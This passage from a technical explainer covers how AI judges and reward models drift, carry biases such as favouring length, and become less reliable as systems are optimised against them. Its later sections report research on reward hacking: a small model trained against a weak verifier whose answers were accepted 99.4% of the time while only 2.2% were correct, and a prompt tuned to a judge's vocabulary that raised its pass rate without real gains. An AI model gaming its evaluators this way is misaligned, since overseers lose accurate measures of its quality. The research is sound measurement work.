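| Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |

The shifts are in standard deviations of the scores. Only Qwen's shift on the anchors was about the same size as its shift on the wider pool. For Gemma, the shift on the wider pool was small enough to be noise. If the developer had corrected all new scores by the shift on the anchors, the correction would have been too small for GPT and too large for Gemma. Anchors that resemble the current outputs would probably reduce this error, but a reliable correction still needs fresh audits under the new version.

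The average can also hide a worse problem. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new version gave 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score. The average score rose, which looks like greater leniency, but no correction to the average could have made the new version useful. Zhang and Yang therefore propose testing a new version with about 200 judge calls on anchors before it goes into use. The developer first checks whether the scores still separate good items from bad ones, then whether the ranking has changed, and corrects the average only if the scores pass both checks.

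### When the judge stays the same but the outputs change

Anchors can't detect a bias that changes because new kinds of output arrive. If an update to the chatbot reduces the share of formatted answers from 90% to 50% and leaves quality the same, the offset of the earlier judge that favours formatting falls from 0.164 to 0.10, and the average score falls by 0.064. The anchors contain the same answers as before, so their gap doesn't change. Li's rule could then give the verdict "system". That would be right because the chatbot changed and the judge did not, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the answers had become worse.

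*PromptOps* uses the term "judge drift" when a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases it scores have changed. Its experiments used streams of 500 messages from online-shop conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5. The mix of ratings changed abruptly after message 214. Software rewrote the judge's prompt at set points, including messages 163 and 265, so the model and prompt stayed the same in between. The table gives the average size of the error in two types of stream for a GPT-5.4-nano judge whose scoring rubric the software rewrote.

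| Messages | Error, first type of stream | Error, second type of stream |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the change | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 215–265, after the change, same prompt | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| 266–417, after the next rewrite | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| 418–500, after the last rewrite | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The error nearly doubled in one type of stream and tripled in the other, although nobody had changed the judge. An anchor set from the earlier messages would have shown only random variation. Immediately after the change, the tuned prompt was 12% and 78% worse than the untuned original in the two types of stream, possibly because the tuning had fitted it too closely to the earlier messages. Error rose less with some other tuning methods, and it fell at least partway back once the software had enough new examples.

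These errors are absolute, so they show that the judge became less accurate but not whether it became more generous or stricter. The software also immediately received human ratings for every message. Few developers have that much feedback, and those relying on sparse audits would notice the change later.

### Reviewing fresh outputs every week

Detecting this kind of drift requires labels on current outputs. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, from Netflix, describes a weekly review that collects them. Each week, the team samples about 300 new explanations from those the judge accepted at once, those it accepted after revision, and those it rejected permanently. At least three people label each explanation, and the majority label becomes the reference.

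The team then measures how often the judge and each rater match the majority, and raises an alert if the judge's rate is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters match the majority on 95%, 90% and 85% of explanations, their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge must reach 80%. If they match it on 95%, 85% and 75%, the judge needs only 65%. This avoids blaming the judge for cases that people also find difficult, but it makes the alarm less sensitive when raters disagree. A standard deviation from three raters is also very rough.

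The team applies the same rule separately to newly added titles. An alert would start a new round of tuning, with a human check before the revised rubric is used. Since the judge stayed within the allowed range throughout the trial, the study doesn't show how quickly the review would catch real drift or how well the response would work. The reviewers did find problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures. Some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every criterion but were confusing.

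### Using both checks

Anchors and fresh audits answer different questions. Anchors show whether the judge still scores the same answers in the same way. Fresh audits show how far its scores are from the experts' grades on the answers the chatbot produces now. Only fresh audits can give the current offset, but anchors can detect a new judge version sooner and need no new labels. A developer who has both can use them to narrow down the cause of a change:

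| Gap on the anchors | Average residual on fresh audits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Any change in the average score reflects a change in quality |
| Changed | Changed | The judge has changed |
| Steady | Changed | The outputs have changed in a way that affects the judge's bias, or the experts' standards have changed |
| Changed | Steady | The judge has changed on answers like the anchors but not on current ones, or two changes have cancelled out |

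The third row has two possible explanations. To decide between them, the developer can ask the current experts to regrade some of the anchors without seeing the old labels. If the new grades are lower on average, the experts have become stricter and the old labels are out of date, so the developer needs to relabel the whole anchor set and calculate a new baseline.

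## When does one offset fail to fit all outputs and systems?

A single offset can correct the average score of a batch without correcting the bias in any individual score. Suppose a judge scores long answers 0.2 too high and short ones 0.2 too low. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the offset is zero. A random sample of 100 audits would also give an offset near zero. The only sign of the problem would be a wider spread of residuals. If their standard deviation is 0.30 within each group, it would be about 0.36 across the batch.

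Suppose the developer uses this judge to compare two chatbots that both have a true average of 0.60. One always writes long answers and scores 0.80, while the other always writes short ones and scores 0.40. Subtracting an offset of zero leaves this false gap of 0.40 unchanged. Real chatbots differ less in answer length, but the error remains. If 70% of one chatbot's answers are long and 30% of the other's are, their offsets are +0.08 and −0.08, and the false gap is 0.16.

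### Shifts, slopes, curves and features

A judge's errors can follow several patterns, and each needs a different correction.

| Pattern | Example of a judge's score | True quality 0.2 | True quality 0.5 | True quality 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | quality + 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Wrong slope | 0.25 + half the quality | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Curve | square root of quality | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
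| Bias tied to a feature | quality + 0.2 if long, − 0.2 if short | 0.40 or 0.00 | 0.70 or 0.30 | 1.00 or 0.60 |

Only the first is a constant offset. The judge with the wrong slope overrates weak answers and underrates strong ones, so its offset depends on how good the chatbot is, much as a pass/fail judge's does. It also halves the measured gap between any two chatbots. A developer can correct a slope or a curve by converting each score to the quality that answers with that score usually have.

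No such conversion works when the bias depends on a feature such as length. In the last row, a score of 0.70 could come from a long answer with a true quality of 0.50 or a short one with a true quality of 0.90, so the developer needs to know the length as well as the score to recover the true quality.

These patterns can look alike in an audit. Suppose the judge with the wrong slope ignores length, but long answers have an average quality of 0.8 and short ones 0.4. The average residual is then −0.15 for long answers and +0.05 for short ones, as if the judge penalized length. Long and short answers with similar reference labels would show no difference in average residual.

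Noise can also lower the slope of a line that predicts labels from scores. Some answers get high scores through luck, so high-scoring answers tend to have labels below their scores, even if the judge has no systematic bias. The slope will therefore usually be below 1. The line is still the right one for correcting scores, but we can't conclude from its slope alone that the judge exaggerates differences.

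### What a calibration curve can recover

*Who Drifted* tested how well a judge's scores can be corrected using the scores alone. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored chatbot answers on five criteria, and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the reference scores. Li fitted three corrections to 600 answers and tested them on another 600. The corrections were a constant shift, a straight line, and an isotonic curve, which can take any shape that never falls as the score rises.

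| Criterion | Cheap judge's average error | Correlation with the reference | Slope of the line | Fall in typical error after the straight-line correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 19% |
| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 6% |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 16% |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 49% |

One offset for all five criteria would be wrong. Subtracting the helpfulness offset of 0.13 from the correctness scores would change their error from 0.01 to 0.12 in the opposite direction.

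For helpfulness, the table's figures imply that a shift alone would reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error by about 17%, and the mild rescaling adds only 2 percentage points. For complexity, a shift alone would reduce the error by about 36%, so the slope matters more. The isotonic curve did about as well as the straight line on every criterion, which Li attributes to the judge using only five score levels.

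For verbosity, the correction halves the error by removing a large average bias, but it can't add information that the judge's scores lack. With a correlation of only 0.23, the corrected scores are just 3% more accurate than giving every answer the same average score. In prediction-powered inference, each reference label combined with the judge's scores would be as informative as 2.9 labels for helpfulness but only 1.06 for verbosity.

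These errors are relative to another model, so they would miss any bias that the two Gemini judges share.

Changing the judge can also affect scores differently across criteria. When Li gave the expensive judge a stricter prompt, its average scores fell by 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.04 for complexity, but rose by 0.03 for verbosity.

### How preferences differ between judges

Xu and colleagues, who proved that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from bias, also measured how fifteen judges respond to elaborate writing. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, with five entirely correct answers in each set, and added authoritative-sounding filler to some answers regardless of quality. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The researchers then tested how many of the five entirely correct answers a ranking would find, with and without a correction for elaboration.

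| Judge | Preference for elaborate answers (c) | Top five found, uncorrected | Top five found, corrected | Answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.45 | 64% | 86% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 60% | 87% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | 80% | 100% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% | 5 |
| Phi-4 | +0.34 | 86% | 92% | 10 |
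| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.98 | 12% | 8% | 5 |

The other six judges had preferences between +0.14 and +0.63 and found all five answers without help. Given two equally good answers, a judge with c = +1.78 would choose the elaborate one 86% of the time, compared with 27% for a judge with c = −0.98. Because of the prior, only comparisons between judges are meaningful.

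The correction raised recall, the share of the top five found, by 0.20 to 0.32 on the first five judges. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant. With five answer sets, an exact test cannot produce a p-value below 0.06 however large the effect, so the other three gains are promising but unproven. A simple version of the correction, which ranks the answers first and then removes the part of their scores that length explains, worked equally well, at 85% recall.

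Correcting a judge that has little or no bias can lower its recall. Recall fell from 86% to 79% for a simulated judge with no bias. It also fell for Claude Haiku 4.5, which mildly preferred terse answers, although that drop was one answer out of 15.

The same judge can be biased on one set of outputs and not on another. On one deliberately misleading part of LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while people did so in 13%. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the judge chose the longer answer in 55% of pairs and people in 56%. Correcting for length and format greatly improved the judge's agreement with people on the first set but barely changed it on the second (94% before, 93% after).

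On SummEval, by contrast, length correlated with quality, and the correction made results worse. It also made results worse on Nectar, a dataset with seven chatbot answers to each prompt, where the share of the top two answers identified fell from 58% to 52%. But Nectar's reference ranking came from GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues say also favors detailed answers, so the drop may partly reflect a bias that the judge and the reference share.

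### Turning on a correction only when labels support it

A developer often won't know whether length is a sign of quality in a new task. Xu and colleagues suggest using a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction. The developer gets verdicts on some pairs of answers from people or a strong judge, then checks whether the corrected or the uncorrected ranking agrees better with those verdicts. Xu and colleagues call this a gate, because the developer applies the correction only if the labels support it.

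They tested the gate on five judges, using some tasks where the correction would help and others where longer answers tended to be better. For each of 60 answer sets, they drew the trusted labels 100 times.

| Trusted labels | Turned on where it would help | Wrongly turned on, out of 6,000 decisions | Top five found where it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 70% |
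| 20 | 49% | 0 | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 74% |

Without any correction, the ranking found 61% of the top five, and with the correction always on it found 85%. The gate with 40 labels therefore achieved about five eighths of the possible gain. It is a cautious rule that often leaves a useful correction off. (As the paper words it, the gate opens even if the two rankings agree with the labels equally well. With five labels such ties would be common, so the low rates suggest that the tested version required a clear improvement.)

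The gate made no errors in 6,000 decisions, but those decisions reuse the same 60 answer sets, so they are weaker evidence than 6,000 independent decisions would be. If the gate were vulnerable to error on 6% of answer sets, a sample of 60 would still have a 2.4% chance of including none of them. Xu and colleagues therefore report an upper limit of 6% on the error rate with 10 or more labels, and 11.5% with five.

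Forty labels from a strong judge cost about 14 cents, ten times as much as having the cheap judge evaluate the whole answer set. The expense makes more sense if the developer can reuse the decision for many similar sets. Expert labels would cost far more, but a strong judge is a risky substitute. If it also favours elaborate answers, its labels will make the correction look harmful and the gate will reject it.

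### Judges that favour or penalise particular sources

The source of an output can matter as well as its style. A common worry is that a judge overrates its own answers. This is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. All ten models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen them. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other models' sets, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower, and a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 lower.

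Much of this came from differences in quality. Nearly every judge gave Kimi's sets high scores, for example. After adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that barely distinguished between the sets, with at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion falling on two adjacent scores. With those judges included, the average was +0.18 in the basic statistical model, but there was no significant average effect in a model that let self-preference vary between judges. Self-preference still varied substantially in that second model, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points between judges. A particular judge can therefore be biased even when the average is near zero, just as the judge that favours long answers was biased despite having an offset of zero.

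Telling a judge who produced an output had a clearer effect. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it the judge's own than when it credited another language model, regardless of who had chosen it. Compared with their scores without a label, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for "own" sets by 0.28 and barely changed the others, while GPT-5.5 did not change its scores for "own" sets and lowered the others by 0.34. In a follow-up on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores.

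Naming a source can also change a judge's scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added cues such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" to the start of otherwise identical answers. Across seven judges and seven types of cue, negative cues lowered scores more than positive ones raised them, and the effects varied with the type of cue and the subject. Developers can easily prevent this kind of bias by removing names and labels before the judge sees an output.

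Hiding the source won't remove every difference. Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own programs were still 0.065 too high after calibration. The reference scores came from tests, so better programs can't explain the gap. But GPT-4o-mini could be overrating some feature of the code it writes without recognizing the code as its own.

### Applying one system's offset to another

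Suppose the developer audits the verbose chatbot from the opening example, finds an offset of +0.2, and subtracts it from every chatbot's score. The verbose chatbot's estimate is now correct, at 0.60. But the terse chatbot's estimate falls from 0.40 to 0.20, although its true average is 0.60. The correction has doubled the terse chatbot's error, and the gap between the two estimates is still 0.4.

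An offset can fail to transfer because the mix of outputs changes, as it does here, or because the judge treats the same kind of output differently when it comes from another system. If only the mix changes, the developer can measure an offset for each group and weight those offsets by the new mix. With 70% long answers, for example, the offset is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.08. If the offsets within the groups also change, the developer needs audits of the new system.

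Landesberg and Narayan use such audits to routinely check their fitted curve. The developer collects 50 to 200 labels for each new system and calculates the average residual from the curve. If this average differs significantly from zero, the developer either fits a new curve or stops reporting absolute scores for that system. In their test with four new systems, they divided the usual 5% significance level by four to limit false alarms.

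The deliberately unhelpful chatbot, which the curve overrated by 0.31, failed this check. The error made its absolute score wrong but didn't change the ranking, and the chatbot still came last. The other three passed, so their corrected scores match GPT-5's on average, but they may not match people's.

A pass is weak evidence if the sample is small. With 50 labels, residuals with a standard deviation of 0.30, and their significance level, the check would miss an offset of 0.10 more than half the time. The developer should therefore report the interval as well as the pass or fail result. In this example, its half-width would be about 0.08 at the ordinary 95% level, which may be too wide for a release decision.

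A chatbot can also pass the check when the judge's errors cancel. Under the judge from the opening example, this would happen with a new chatbot that gave equal numbers of long and short answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the answers into ten bins and checking the residuals in each. Checking long and short answers separately would target this bias more directly.

Guarantees about bias have similar limits. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) add noise to a judge's scores to limit the effect of changes such as new formatting. They found that sensitivity to formatting varied considerably between four judges, and they state that their guarantee covers only the outputs on which they measured the bias.

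### Testing whether the offset is constant

To test for a difference between two groups, the developer audits a random sample from each and subtracts one average residual from the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the residuals in a group and n is the number of audits. Suppose 50 long answers have an average residual of +0.17, 50 short ones have −0.19, and both standard deviations are 0.30. The difference is 0.36 and its standard error is 0.06, so the 95% interval is about 0.24 to 0.48. One offset clearly doesn't fit both groups.

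Before starting, the developer can calculate how many audits the test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% significance level, the number in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

| True difference between the groups | Audits in each group (s = 0.30) |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 36 |
| 0.10 | 142 |
| 0.05 | 566 |

The first row is slightly optimistic because the formula assumes larger samples. The large bias in the opening example would be easy to detect, but halving the difference quadruples the number of audits needed.

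How small a difference the test must detect depends on how much the mix of outputs might change. When the mix changes, the overall offset changes by the difference between the two groups' offsets times the change in their shares. If long answers have an offset 0.10 higher than short ones, and their share rises from 50% to 60%, the overall offset rises by only 0.01. If the share might rise by 40 points and the developer can tolerate an error of 0.02, the test must detect a difference of 0.05, which takes 1,132 audits in total. Auditing the new outputs directly may then take fewer audits.

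A random sample can leave too few audits in a small group. If only 10% of answers are long, 100 random audits will include about 10 of them, and the standard error of the difference between long and short answers will be 0.10, compared with 0.06 if the audits were split equally. The developer can audit equal numbers from each group, then reweight the residuals to estimate the overall offset.

Failing to find a difference between groups doesn't prove that the offset is constant. With 142 audits in each group and an observed difference of 0.02, the interval for the true difference runs from −0.05 to +0.09. The developer can treat the groups as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the range of differences they are willing to ignore.

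The same audits can be used to test several features, such as length, formatting and topic, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Dividing the significance level by ten brings this back to about 5% but requires about 70% more audits for the same power, so it is best to choose a few likely features beforehand.

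Pooling all topics can hide a large problem in one of them. *Who Drifted* simulated a drop in helpfulness that affected only creative tasks. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of this drop, even when the strong judge scored 30% of answers. Separate tests for each topic detected it in nearly three quarters of the runs. The simulated problem was a drop in quality rather than a bias, but pooling dilutes both in the same way.

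### What the remedies cost in audits

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the offset to within ±0.05 for each of 20 chatbots. With residuals that have a standard deviation of 0.30, one offset takes 139 audits. The total depends on how much the chatbots can share:

| Remedy | Audits for 20 chatbots | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One offset for all | 139 | The offset is the same for every chatbot |
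| An offset for long answers and one for short | 278 | Within each group, the offset is the same for every chatbot |
| A fitted curve, with a check of each new chatbot | About 1,200 to 4,050 | The curve fits every chatbot that passes the check |
| Partial pooling | About 2,600 | The chatbots' offsets cluster around a common average |
| Fresh audits for each chatbot | 2,780 | Nothing about how the offset varies |

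**Group offsets** take little work because the developer can reuse them. But the number of groups grows quickly. Two lengths, two formats and six topics make 24 groups. The offsets also correct only for features the developer thought to include.

**A fitted curve** can correct a wrong slope and include features such as length. Adding length to Landesberg and Narayan's curve raised the share of system pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, although the typical error in the absolute scores rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026. A curve is also unreliable for scores outside the range of the audited answers, because there are no labels there to fit it to.

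The row for the curve is based on 250 labels to fit it, as in one of their main examples, plus 50 to 200 labels for each of the other 19 chatbots. They estimate that checks add 10% to 20% to the total cost, but their labels came from GPT-5 at about a fifth of a cent each. If human experts supplied the labels, the checks could easily cost more than everything else.

**Partial pooling** is a compromise between one offset for all and a separate one for each chatbot. The estimate for a chatbot is

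w × its own average residual + (1 − w) × the average over all chatbots

w = v / (v + s²/n)

where v is the variance of the true offsets between chatbots. Suppose those offsets have a standard deviation of 0.10, so v is 0.01, and the developer audits 10 answers from each chatbot. Then w is 0.53. If one chatbot's average residual is +0.20 and the overall average is +0.05, its estimated offset is +0.13. The typical error of such estimates is about 0.07, against 0.095 from each chatbot's own audits alone, which would need 19 audits per chatbot to do as well.

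Pooling saves the same nine audits per chatbot however large the sample is. This nearly halves the work when the developer needs only a rough figure, but hardly matters when 139 audits would otherwise be necessary. Pooling is also least accurate for unusual systems. With 10 audits, a chatbot whose offset is 0.31 above the average would get an estimate only about 0.16 above it. Fresh audits are therefore worthwhile when a system differs greatly from the others or a release decision depends on its absolute score.

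## What happens when a system is optimised against the evaluator?

Developers use automated evaluators to improve systems as well as to measure them. They train a model to earn a higher reward, pick the best-scoring of several answers, or keep a new prompt if it raises the score. These methods all favour outputs that the evaluator overrates, so an offset measured before optimisation is usually too small afterwards. A bias that is the same for every answer to a prompt is the exception, because it doesn't affect most training.

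### Offsets that cancel in training

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. Suppose four answers score 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.75, so training uses −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. If the judge scored every answer 0.10 lower, the mean would also fall by 0.10 and the four differences would stay the same.

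Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting version. The ideal result of such training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding 0.10 to every reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out, the shift can even differ between prompts. A judge could be 0.30 too generous on every essay and 0.10 too harsh on every proof without changing what the model learns. For the same reason, a developer can't repair the training by subtracting an audited offset from every reward.

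Thresholds are one exception. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if its score is at least 0.80, and 0 otherwise. With an offset of +0.10, an answer with a true quality of 0.72 scores 0.82 and gets the same reward as one with a true quality of 0.95, so training doesn't favour the better answer. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't correct this, because the threshold has already been applied. If every answer in a group passes, they all equal the mean, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

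**Rewards for each step** are another. Suppose a judge adds an offset of +0.05 to its score for each step an AI agent takes, and training adds up the scores. Two attempts at a task both deserve a total of 1, but one takes 10 steps and the other 30. They receive 1.5 and 2.5, and subtracting the mean leaves −0.5 and +0.5, so training favours the longer attempt. With an offset of −0.05, training would favour the shorter one and might teach the agent to give up early. In general, an offset of b per step leaves an error of b × (number of steps − average number of steps). Scoring each attempt once, at the end, avoids this error.

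### Why the rest of the bias grows

Suppose a chatbot's answers to a question have an average true quality of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The judge's offset is +0.10, and its remaining errors also have a standard deviation of 0.08 and are unrelated to quality. The chatbot uses best-of-n sampling: it writes several answers to each question and shows the user the one the judge scores highest.

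| Answers per question | Average score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Offset on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.66 | +0.16 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

The judge hasn't changed, and its offset over all the answers is still +0.10. But an answer can come first by being good or by being overrated, and here the two contribute equally. In general, the share of the rise in score that is real equals

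variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of the judge's errors)

Training has a similar but more lasting effect, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the judge overrates a recognisable feature, such as formatting, the model can learn to produce it every time.

The same can happen when a developer only edits a prompt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a defect-finding system whose new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

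### Separating the true gain from the change in offset

A score is true quality plus offset, so

measured gain = true gain + change in offset

Wahi suggests reporting this change in offset, which separates the bias that optimisation added from the bias that was there at the start. Suppose the developer audits a chatbot before training and audits a fresh sample of its answers afterwards:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
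|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 0.72 | 0.85 | +0.13 |
| Audited offset | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| Estimated true quality | 0.63 | 0.65 | +0.02 |

The true gain is 0.02, which only just brings the chatbot up to the release standard of 0.65 used in the earlier examples. A developer who subtracted the old offset from both scores would report a gain of 0.13 and a final quality of 0.76, well above that standard.

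Small gains are hard to confirm. With 100 audits at each stage, the 95% interval for the true gain is about ±0.083, as in the earlier comparison of two chatbots. This interval rules out the reported gain of 0.13, but the chatbot may still have become worse. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about 1,730 audits at each stage.

### When true quality falls while the score rises

In the best-of-n example, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality can fall with real reward models. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the standard for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models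 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the outputs with the gold model.

The small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called reward overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues set both scores to average zero for the starting system, so any later gap between them is entirely a change in offset.

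They measured how far the system had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between its new and old output probabilities (zero if they are identical). The gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α is the initial benefit of optimisation, and β is how quickly that benefit disappears. This β is unrelated to the penalty above. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or about 148 answers per question. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

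They think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence only acted like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

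*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well too. A correction for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Research that Wahi reviews describes conditions under which true quality instead keeps rising, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

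Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far more preference data can help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, newer reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable true gain was roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the system further brings no more true gain and risks overoptimisation.

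### When removing one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers might subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward of

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four times at each of three penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the results changed as follows:

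| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-ended accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both to change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their explanation is that hedging takes words and reward models score confident answers higher, so a model under pressure to be brief drops its hedges.

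The experiment is good evidence that a correction which works on its target can do damage elsewhere, but weaker evidence for the explanation. Expressed confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and some of that fall may have happened because short answers leave things out.

Audits of the original outputs wouldn't have revealed the problem. Many published corrections estimate how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed set of outputs, then subtract that amount. This guarantees that the dependence is zero in that set, but the trained model writes different outputs, in which the reward may depend on length and other features differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the fixed set can determine whether training on the corrected reward will improve the model, even if the developer knows the true quality of every output in the set. They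 construct cases with identical audit data and the same corrected reward but different starting models. In one case training improves true quality with no side effects, and in others it introduces a new bias or makes the model worse.

They also re-tested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length. Across all answers in a standard test set, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models tended to give shorter answers higher rewards after the correction. For three of them, the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before the correction.

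They propose using the corrected reward in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, preferably from at least two starting models, and then measuring true quality and other likely biases in the outputs. Even this test can't detect a new bias in a feature that nobody measures. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

### Using random audits to correct the training

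Some training uses a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer, for example by running code against tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study verifiers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The offset is then the share of all answers that are accepted errors, and

acceptance rate = share correct + share accepted in error

Training increases how often the evaluator accepts the system's answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Even the complete training record can't show how many accepted answers are correct, because it would look the same if all of them were. This is the observability problem again, and only labels from outside the evaluator solve it.

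The experiment used a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The model was first trained on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were errors the verifier would accept, and 40% were errors the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct, so the offset had grown to about 97 percentage points.

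Random audits can correct the training itself. Training adjusts the model along a gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Moya and colleagues give an estimate of the part of this gradient that comes from accepted errors:

estimated error gradient = (1/n) × sum over audited errors of (gradient of the answer's log-probability / chance of an audit)

where n counts all the answers in the batch, audited or not. This is the same inverse-probability weighting as for unequal audits, so the estimate is right on average. The full reward gradient is the gradient for correct answers plus the gradient for accepted errors. Subtracting the estimate therefore leaves, on average, the direction that raises true correctness fastest.

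Their own method also adjusts the correction so that it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment. Any reduction it causes in accepted errors then comes with an equal increase in correct answers. The model reached 97.2% correct with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a quarter audited.

This is an impressive recovery, but a quarter is a lot to audit. An estimate that is right on average can be very noisy in any one batch. Suppose a batch has 500 answers, 150 of them accepted errors, and the developer audits 1% of the accepted answers. The audit has a 22% chance of finding no errors, and each error it does find counts a hundred times. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a single noisy correction may fail to oppose the errors, and they leave training with limited and imperfect audits to future work.

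### Gains that come from selection noise

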